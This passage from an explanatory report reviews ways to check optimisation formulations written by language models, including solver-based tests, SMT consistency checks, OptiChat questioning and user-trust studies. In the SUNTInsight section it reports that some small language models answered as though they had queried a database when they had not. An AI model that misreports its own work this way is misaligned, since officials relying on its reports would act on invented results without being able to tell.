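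Even these tests miss some errors. If a formula doubles every cost, all the comparisons stay the same. Li and Hai call this harmless because the best plan does not change, but an official who needs the figure for her budget would see 3,900 instead of 1,950. The tests also miss an invented condition, such as a limit of 50 vehicles, if it has no effect at any of the tested values. A single price in the wrong unit passes every test that changes only that number, because raising the price still moves the cost in the right direction. Swapping two equivalent items can expose this error, but many problems have no such pair.

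### When the software misreads the request

A correct formulation is guaranteed to pass only if the software has the correct role for each number. In the experiment with planted errors, this information came from human annotations of the problems. In practice, a language model has to extract it from the request.

Suppose it lists the van's 12 seats as a requirement, like the 240 pupils who need a ride. Raising a requirement should never lower the cost. But if vans had 15 seats, the town could use 2 buses and 8 vans, cutting the cost from 1,950 to 1,720. The test would reject a correct formulation because of a mistake in the list.

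Li and Hai found that such mistakes were common. They used Qwen2.5-7B both to list the roles and to write formulations for NL4Opt problems. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that gave the right answer. Li and Hai reviewed each flag with the help of a language model.

| What the review found | Flags |
|---|---|
| The flag exposed a real error that happened not to change the answer | 5 |
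| The flag came from a misreading, but the formulation had a different fault | 31 |
| The flag came from a misreading, and the formulation was correct | 119 |

The false-alarm rate in use was far from zero. Of the formulations that the tests flagged, 62.7 per cent gave a wrong answer. The share among all formulations was about 62 per cent, so a flag was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

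The software can reduce false flags by treating a test as inconclusive when the list calls a number a requirement but the formulation uses it as a coefficient. With this rule, flags on formulations with right answers dropped from 155 to 13, and 92.0 per cent of flagged formulations gave a wrong answer. But the tests caught only 15.9 per cent of the formulations with wrong answers, down from 27.6 per cent.

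Results were better with a stronger language model. When DeepSeek V4 Flash did both jobs on MAMO-Complex, the tests flagged 17 formulations, all of which had wrong answers.

Li and Hai also combined their tests with a language-model judge, using the altered formulations from the earlier comparison. Together, the two methods caught 106 of 108 errors, not counting the 24 harmless alterations. Both methods caught 62 of these errors, only the judge caught 43, and only the tests caught one. The solver added very little detection here, and its main contribution was proof, which could help a user decide which warnings to take seriously.

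### Asking the language model smaller questions

A language model that struggles to judge a whole formulation may still be able to judge whether one particular plan is allowed. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to prepare such questions. The language model answers them from the request alone, and the software checks whether its answers agree with the formulation.

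For each constraint, the solver looks for three plans: one that meets it with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that breaks it. The language model then classifies each plan as acceptable or unacceptable. In an example about storing timber, a faulty program divides the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000 and so limits the stock to 20 units. Stocks of 19 and 20 satisfy the program, but 21 does not. The language model can determine from the description that all three are acceptable, and the disagreement over 21 reveals the error.

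A different set of questions tests the objective. The solver finds the best plan, the software hides one of the plan's values, and the language model must work it out from the others. The faulty timber program charges for the same storage several times. Given the purchases, sales and stock, the language model charges for storage once per quarter and gets a different profit from the program's.

This method could catch a missing driver limit even though the formulation has no such limit to test. The solver will return 20 vans as the cheapest plan that fills exactly 240 seats. The language model must then judge whether a town with 10 drivers can run 20 vans, which is much easier than noticing a missing line in a page of code. The substitution error in RetailOpt-190 might also be easier to catch this way, since a question about giving one premium customer the basic product has an obvious answer.

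The objection about shared blind spots still partly applies, because a language model that misunderstands the request may make the same mistake when answering a simple question. VeriSimpl also selects the highest-scoring of up to ten programs, so if they all share a fault, it will still select a faulty one, though a low score would be a warning. Abdul Rahman and colleagues report consistent accuracy gains on four test sets and say their scores can identify a substantial group of answers that deserve high confidence.

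### Comparing the mathematics, the code and the report

A front end often produces a formulation in mathematical notation, a program meant to implement it, and a report of the result. These can contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues built ORSMT, which uses an SMT solver to find such contradictions. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, and it can produce those values if they exist.

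ORSMT translates the mathematics and the program into the same exact form and asks:

- Is there a plan that the program allows but the mathematics forbids, or the reverse?
- Are there two plans that the program and the mathematics rank differently?
- Is the reported plan feasible, is its stated cost right, and does any better plan exist?

Suppose the mathematics includes b + v ≤ 10 but the program omits it. ORSMT would find a plan, such as 20 vans, that satisfies the program's constraints but violates the mathematical ones. If no plan satisfies one set of constraints but not the other, the program and the mathematics describe the same set of plans. Unlike a test that tries selected numbers, this check covers every possible plan, but only for the figures in the current request.

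In the outputs from the six Qwen2.5 models, ORSMT could settle this comparison in 9,772 cases. In 1,905 of these, about a fifth, the program and the mathematics described different problems, even though the same language model had written both in the same response.

Agreement within a pair does not guarantee a correct answer. Of the 7,867 pairs that matched, 4,588 (58 per cent) gave the correct answer. Most of the others presumably implemented a wrong formulation faithfully, though some of the test answers may also have been wrong.

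Zhang and colleagues' main result is that their system raised the share of outputs with matching mathematics and code from 43.2 to 88.2 per cent, and the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 40.2 per cent. But the version that produced these figures keeps any numerical answer from the original program, right or wrong, and rebuilds the mathematics and code to fit it. The extra correct answers therefore come from requests that had not produced a numerical answer at first. A town that had received the 20-van plan would still receive it, along with mathematics that matched it.

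A separate experiment on the 1,905 mismatched outputs did allow the answers to change. After repair, 50.9 per cent were correct and had matching mathematics and code, compared with 49.4 per cent for Opt-Verifier and 44.8 per cent for ReLoop. The lead over Opt-Verifier is small enough to be due to chance.

ORSMT can also compare a formulation with the request if someone has turned the relevant sentence into a logical condition. It could then check whether the formulation allows more vehicles than there are drivers, and so catch a missing driver limit even if both the mathematics and the program omit it. In the experiments, some of these conditions came from published reference formulations. For an ordinary request, a language model would have to propose them for review. When ORSMT cannot translate a sentence, it marks that sentence as undecided, which is more accurate than counting it as a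 pass.

Problem size is another limit. ORSMT settled almost every problem with fewer than 100 constraints within ten seconds, but only 4 of the 14 problems with at least 1,000. It also handles only problems that are linear or that it can rewrite as linear, so it could not check a traffic simulation. SimTIO's checks on completed trips and teleports suit a simulator better, but they compare a plan with the unchanged city, not with the user's request.

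### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The correct school formulation would pass every check in this section. If the town assumed there would be a spare van or a limit on journey times but didn't say so, none of the checks would find the omission, because the formulation doesn't contradict anything in the request.

Some tools can fill in conditions that are standard for a type of problem. Opt-Verifier, for example, fills in the condition that water entering a reservoir must also leave it. *OptiLoop* (2026) describes a system that gives the language model a library of ready-made conditions, such as limits on warehouse space and truck loads. A library helps with conditions that any specialist would assume, but it can't supply those specific to one case, such as the longest bus ride a particular town will accept for a child.

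Filling gaps in a request also produces false alarms. In Li and Hai's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly rejected correct formulations mostly because they allowed fractions. The reference formulations allowed fractions too, but the language model had treated the quantities as whole numbers, and it was as confident about this as about its correct verdicts. Whole numbers would have been the right assumption for buses. When the request doesn't make clear whether fractions are allowed, only the person who made it can decide.

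In Boston, software could have tested every proposed timetable against the district's promise of exceptions for certain schools, once someone had defined that promise precisely. But the timetable could still have passed a check against the district's main aims, because stability was not one of them.

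## Whether users can recognise a wrong answer

Most tools rely on the user to catch errors that automatic checks miss. The usual reasoning, as Li, Wickman and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Abstract Operations Research Modeling Using Natural Language Inputs*, is that a generated formulation can guarantee a solution that meets the operational constraints once a user has reviewed and validated it. But they say the reviewer needs a good understanding of mathematical programming. Their own tool, NL2OR, is for people without that understanding, so it hides the formulation and gives them a written report. It checks for errors such as undefined variables, but a school formulation that left out the driver limit would pass.

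"Human review" can mean several things. An official could read the formulation and notice that no line limits the number of drivers. She could look at the plan and notice that 20 vans need 20 drivers. Or she could read only the report, "the cheapest plan is 20 vans, at 1,800 a day", and decide whether to believe it.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether people can do any of these with formulations written by a language model. The closest experiments used other notations or other kinds of error.

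### Reading the formulation

The school formulation is short enough for an official to learn to read, but most real ones are too long. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a tool that explains existing optimisation models in words. The 24 models used to test it have an average of 321 constraints, with a maximum of 2,672, although many of these repeat one rule for different sites or periods.

OptiChat's developers asked 29 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, all with at least a year's experience in optimisation, to describe models from their code. Participants most often reported taking 18 to 40 minutes for a model with a solution, and 23 to 55 minutes for one without, where they also had to find out why it had none. Even a trained reader may therefore need half an hour just to describe a formulation, and noticing that something is missing from it is probably harder.

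The closest evidence on readers without training concerns temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing that engineers use to check designs and generate behaviour for robots. Its rules can look like ordinary language but mean something different. In temporal logic, "the gate stays shut until the bus arrives" normally requires the bus to arrive eventually, but does not require the gate to open when it does.

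*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that if someone misunderstands a rule they have written, the software will apply it anyway. *STL* (2023) tested how well people understand such rules, including people with no training in the notation. It concludes that the rules are not inherently readable and finds that experts overestimate how readable they are.

These results may be too pessimistic for optimisation, because an inequality like b + v ≤ 10 is easier to understand than most temporal logic. But a reader can't study an omitted constraint the way they could study a confusing rule. Having a second language model translate the formulation back into words would make it easier to read, but the official would still have to notice that drivers are missing from the translation.

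### Asking questions about the model

An official who cannot read a formulation may still be able to test it. Li and Hai point out that an experienced analyst checks a junior colleague's model by questioning how it behaves rather than by deriving it again. OptiChat lets people question a model in a similar way, using ordinary language.

An optimisation expert first writes the code. A language model then labels each part in plain words and sorts the user's questions by type. The table shows these types applied to the correct school formulation.

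| Question | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does no plan exist, and what would fix it? | The town has only three drivers | A ready-made function uses the solver to find the conflicting constraints and the smallest change that would help, here one more driver |
| What is this value? | How many seats does a van have? | A ready-made function looks it up: 12 |
| How sensitive is the cost to this number? | Does the number of drivers matter much? | A ready-made function can calculate this only if fractions are allowed, so here OptiChat would ask for a specific change |
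| What if this number changes? | What if there were 12 drivers? | A ready-made function changes the number and the solver runs again: 1,900 |
| Why not choose another option? | Why not use four buses? | The language model writes an extra constraint, b = 4, and the solver runs again: 2,000 |
| What does this mean? | Why does the plan need a driver limit? | The language model answers alone, from the code and the conversation |

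In every row except the last, the answer is based on a calculation or on data in the model. The language model still selects which function to call and which number to change, and it writes the final explanation.

The developers tested OptiChat on 172 questions about the 24 models. For most questions, they counted an answer as correct if OptiChat chose the right function and inputs. For "why not" questions, the new optimal value had to match the expected one, and the developers then checked the added constraints by hand.

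| Type of question | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Correct with o3 | o3 without ready-made functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why no plan exists | 89.7% | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| Looking up a value | 94.9% | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Sensitivity | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| What if | 84.6% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Why not | 62.2% | 78.4% | – |
| All questions | 84.3% | 88.9% | – |

The ready-made functions made a large difference for the more technical questions. "Why not" questions, which always depend on newly written code, had the lowest accuracy. These are also the questions a doubtful official would most naturally ask. The test included no questions that the language model answers alone.

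Both language models are from 2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes will not necessarily be easier to notice. *OptiChat* classes an error as a logic error when the code or function call is valid but does not match what the user meant. Such an error produces a plausible answer to a different question. Logic errors made up 21.9 per cent of GPT-4.1's errors and 65 per cent of o3's. Given the models' overall accuracy, that is roughly 6 logic errors for GPT-4.1 and 12 for o3, even though o3 was the stronger model and made fewer errors in total.

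Even a perfect explanation can mislead a user if the model it explains is wrong. Suppose the school formulation has no driver limit, and the official asks why the plan doesn't use three buses and five vans. The solver tests that option and finds that it costs 150 more. This answer is accurate for the faulty formulation, but it gives her a reason to accept the wrong plan.

One of OptiChat's own examples carries the same risk. A supply-chain model's solution includes building two expensive recovery centres, but managers would prefer fewer. OptiChat shows that the model has no feasible plan with only one. The developers present this as a way to persuade managers to give up outdated practices. That is reasonable if an expert has checked the model, but if a language model wrote it, the managers' doubts might be the only sign of an invented constraint.

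It would be more useful for the school official to ask how many drivers the model assumes. If the formulation doesn't include that number, a truthful answer would reveal the omission. If it includes the number but no constraint uses it, asking for a plan with no drivers would reveal the missing constraint.

### Judging the plan

People may find it easier to judge a plan than a formulation. Liu, Marriott and colleagues tested this in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (2023), using two controlled studies of a routing tool that had no language front end. Participants saw schedules for electricians visiting customers within set time windows, and the aim was to minimise total distance travelled.

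In the first study, 28 people rated two solvers, one that gave near-optimal routes and one whose routes were 30 per cent worse. Participants saw each solver with and without a progress display, which showed each improved schedule the solver had found and a line that fell as the distance shrank.

The second study had 30 participants and added a solver that was 15 per cent worse than the best. One group of ten could only look at the schedules. Another could move customers between electricians and see the new distance. The third could also press a button to find the best order of visits for one electrician.

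| Comparison with the good solver | What participants could see or do | Trusted the worse solver more |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent worse, first study | No progress display | 5 of 28 |
| 30 per cent worse, first study | Progress display for both solvers | 13 of 28 |
| 15 per cent worse, second study | Look only | 5 of 10 |
| 15 per cent worse, second study | Change the schedule and use the button | 0 of 10 |
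| 30 per cent worse, second study | Look only | 2 of 10 |
| 30 per cent worse, second study | Change the schedule and use the button | 0 of 10 |

The progress display raised trust in the poor solver but had no significant effect on trust in the good one. It also made participants feel that they understood both solvers better. Familiarity with optimisation or routing made little difference, since 6 of the 14 experts and 7 of the 14 non-experts trusted the poor solver more when they saw the display.

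The display was convincing but not very informative. The software recorded a schedule only when it improved on the previous best, so the line could only fall. The researchers also scaled the charts so that the slopes looked similar for both solvers. One participant said the line was "clearly dropping down" and took this as proof that the solver was working properly. A front end that lists its steps as it works could be convincing in a similar way, although these studies did not test one.

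Changing the schedule helped because participants could try to improve on the solver's version. With the button, they improved about five of the poor solver's six schedules and three of the middle solver's, but almost none of the good solver's. They trusted a solver less when they could improve on its schedules. Non-experts also spent longer on the task when they could make changes.

These groups were small, most participants were in their twenties, and nobody lost anything by trusting a bad schedule. More importantly, the solutions in the Monash studies were poor but the formulation was right, unlike in cases where a language model gets the formulation wrong. Participants knew the rules and the goal, and the tool measured every change correctly.

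If the formulation is wrong, the solution may be the best answer to the wrong problem. Suppose the official tries changing the 20-van plan in a tool whose formulation omits the driver limit. Every change that still seats all the pupils makes the plan more expensive. If she reasons like the Monash participants, she will trust the plan more because she couldn't find a better one.

Changing the plan can therefore help her judge the solver, but to judge the formulation she needs to compare the plan with an outside source, such as a staff list. She also needs a way to add what she finds to the formulation. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (2020) argues that people should be able to refine the model as well as guide the search, because many problems are hard to specify fully.

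### Trusting the report

A written report can be wrong even if the data and software behind it are sound, because the language model may not have used them. This happened during the development of SUNTInsight, a system for asking questions about bus data in Salvador, Brazil. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Transit Data Into More Targeted Decisions* brought it to wider attention in October 2026, drawing on the research article *An Agentic System for LLM-Driven Public Transportation Analytics* (Borges, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

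SUNTInsight retrieves and summarises data but does not optimise or simulate. Its data cover about 700,000 passengers, 2,000 vehicles and nearly 400 lines between March 2024 and March 2025. When a manager types a request, a language model writes a query in SQL, a standard language for retrieving data. The database runs the query, and the system updates its charts or returns the result to the language model, which writes an answer.

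Borges and colleagues first tried two small language models, Llama-3-Groq-8B-Tool-Use and Mistral NeMo, which often answered as though they had called the database when they had not. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, were similarly inconsistent. Two models with 32 billion parameters were reliable on the tasks the dashboard needed. The team eventually chose gpt-oss:20b, which was about as good for basic tool use, so size alone did not determine reliability. The paper does not report how often each model failed.

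An invented answer is especially hard to catch because it can have the same form as a real one. A front end to an optimiser could label a plan "optimal" without running the solver, and an official who read only the report could not tell.

SUNTInsight displays the query it ran and, for analytical questions, the result. If the software displays only queries that ran, a manager has reason to doubt an answer about the data that appears without one. The manager can also check whether a displayed query matches the request.

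In an example from Borges and colleagues' article, a manager asked for data on line 1637 on "March 5th between 07:00 and 08:00", without giving a year. The query used 5 March 2024. The manager might have wanted 2025, but the assumed year is visible in the query. Descriptions of the example in words were less reliable. PYMNTS gave the year as 2026, and a caption in the article itself gives the time as 5 to 7 am.

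Someone who has never written SQL could probably find the date and time in this query. They would have more trouble checking how it joins two tables, and a mistake there could also change the result. Borges and colleagues did not test whether transport managers notice such errors.

The query results also support only part of the article's conclusion. The query returned 428 records from 103 stops, which showed that crowding varied along the line. Borges and colleagues infer that the operator should run extra short trips on the busy section or regulate the gaps between buses there, instead of adding buses along the whole route. That may be good advice, but it is based on one hour of data, and the system did not calculate the effect of either change.

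### What a reviewer can ask for

Suppose the town currently uses four buses at 2,000 a day, and the tool proposes 20 vans at 1,800. The official reviewing the proposal could ask for evidence that makes a faulty formulation easier to recognise.

| Request | Answer for the 20-van plan | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The objective in words | The lowest daily cost of vehicles | Punctuality and journey times do not count |
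| The binding constraints, meaning those that limit the answer | Only the need for 240 seats | The driver limit should be on the list |
| Who loses | The formulation has no data on individual pupils | Nobody has checked whether some children would have longer rides |
| A comparison with the present plan | 200 a day cheaper, with 16 more drivers | The town has only 10 drivers |

Nobody seems to have tested this checklist on generated formulations. It follows from the weaknesses described above. It works only if the answers come from the solver or the data, because a language model could easily write a convincing paragraph about who loses without calculating anything.

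Asking which constraints are binding can miss one that raises the cost, because people often use the term for constraints that a plan meets with nothing to spare. The correct school plan uses eight of the ten drivers, so the driver limit is not binding in that sense, yet removing it would cut the cost from 1,950 to 1,800. It is better to ask how much cheaper the plan would be without each condition, which the solver can calculate by leaving out one at a time. The University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes another approach, in which machine learning identifies the constraints that mattered most and explains in plain language why some options were rejected.

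A reviewer needs figures for separate groups, and sometimes for individuals, to find out who loses under a plan. In Boston, reviewers could have seen the likely objections before the vote from a list of the schools with the largest changes. Questions asked before solving can establish which groups matter, but reviewers can know the size of each group's loss only once there is a plan.

The official can also use the present plan to test the formulation, by asking the tool to fix the number of buses at four and the number of vans at zero, then calculate the cost. If the tool reports that this plan is impossible, the formulation may contain a condition that does not exist in reality. If it reports 4,000 a day when the town pays 2,000, the costs are wrong. This check would catch the doubled costs that Li and Hai's tests miss.

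It would not reveal the missing driver limit, because four buses are feasible with or without that limit. To notice the omission, the official has to compare the number of drivers the new plan needs with the number the town employs.
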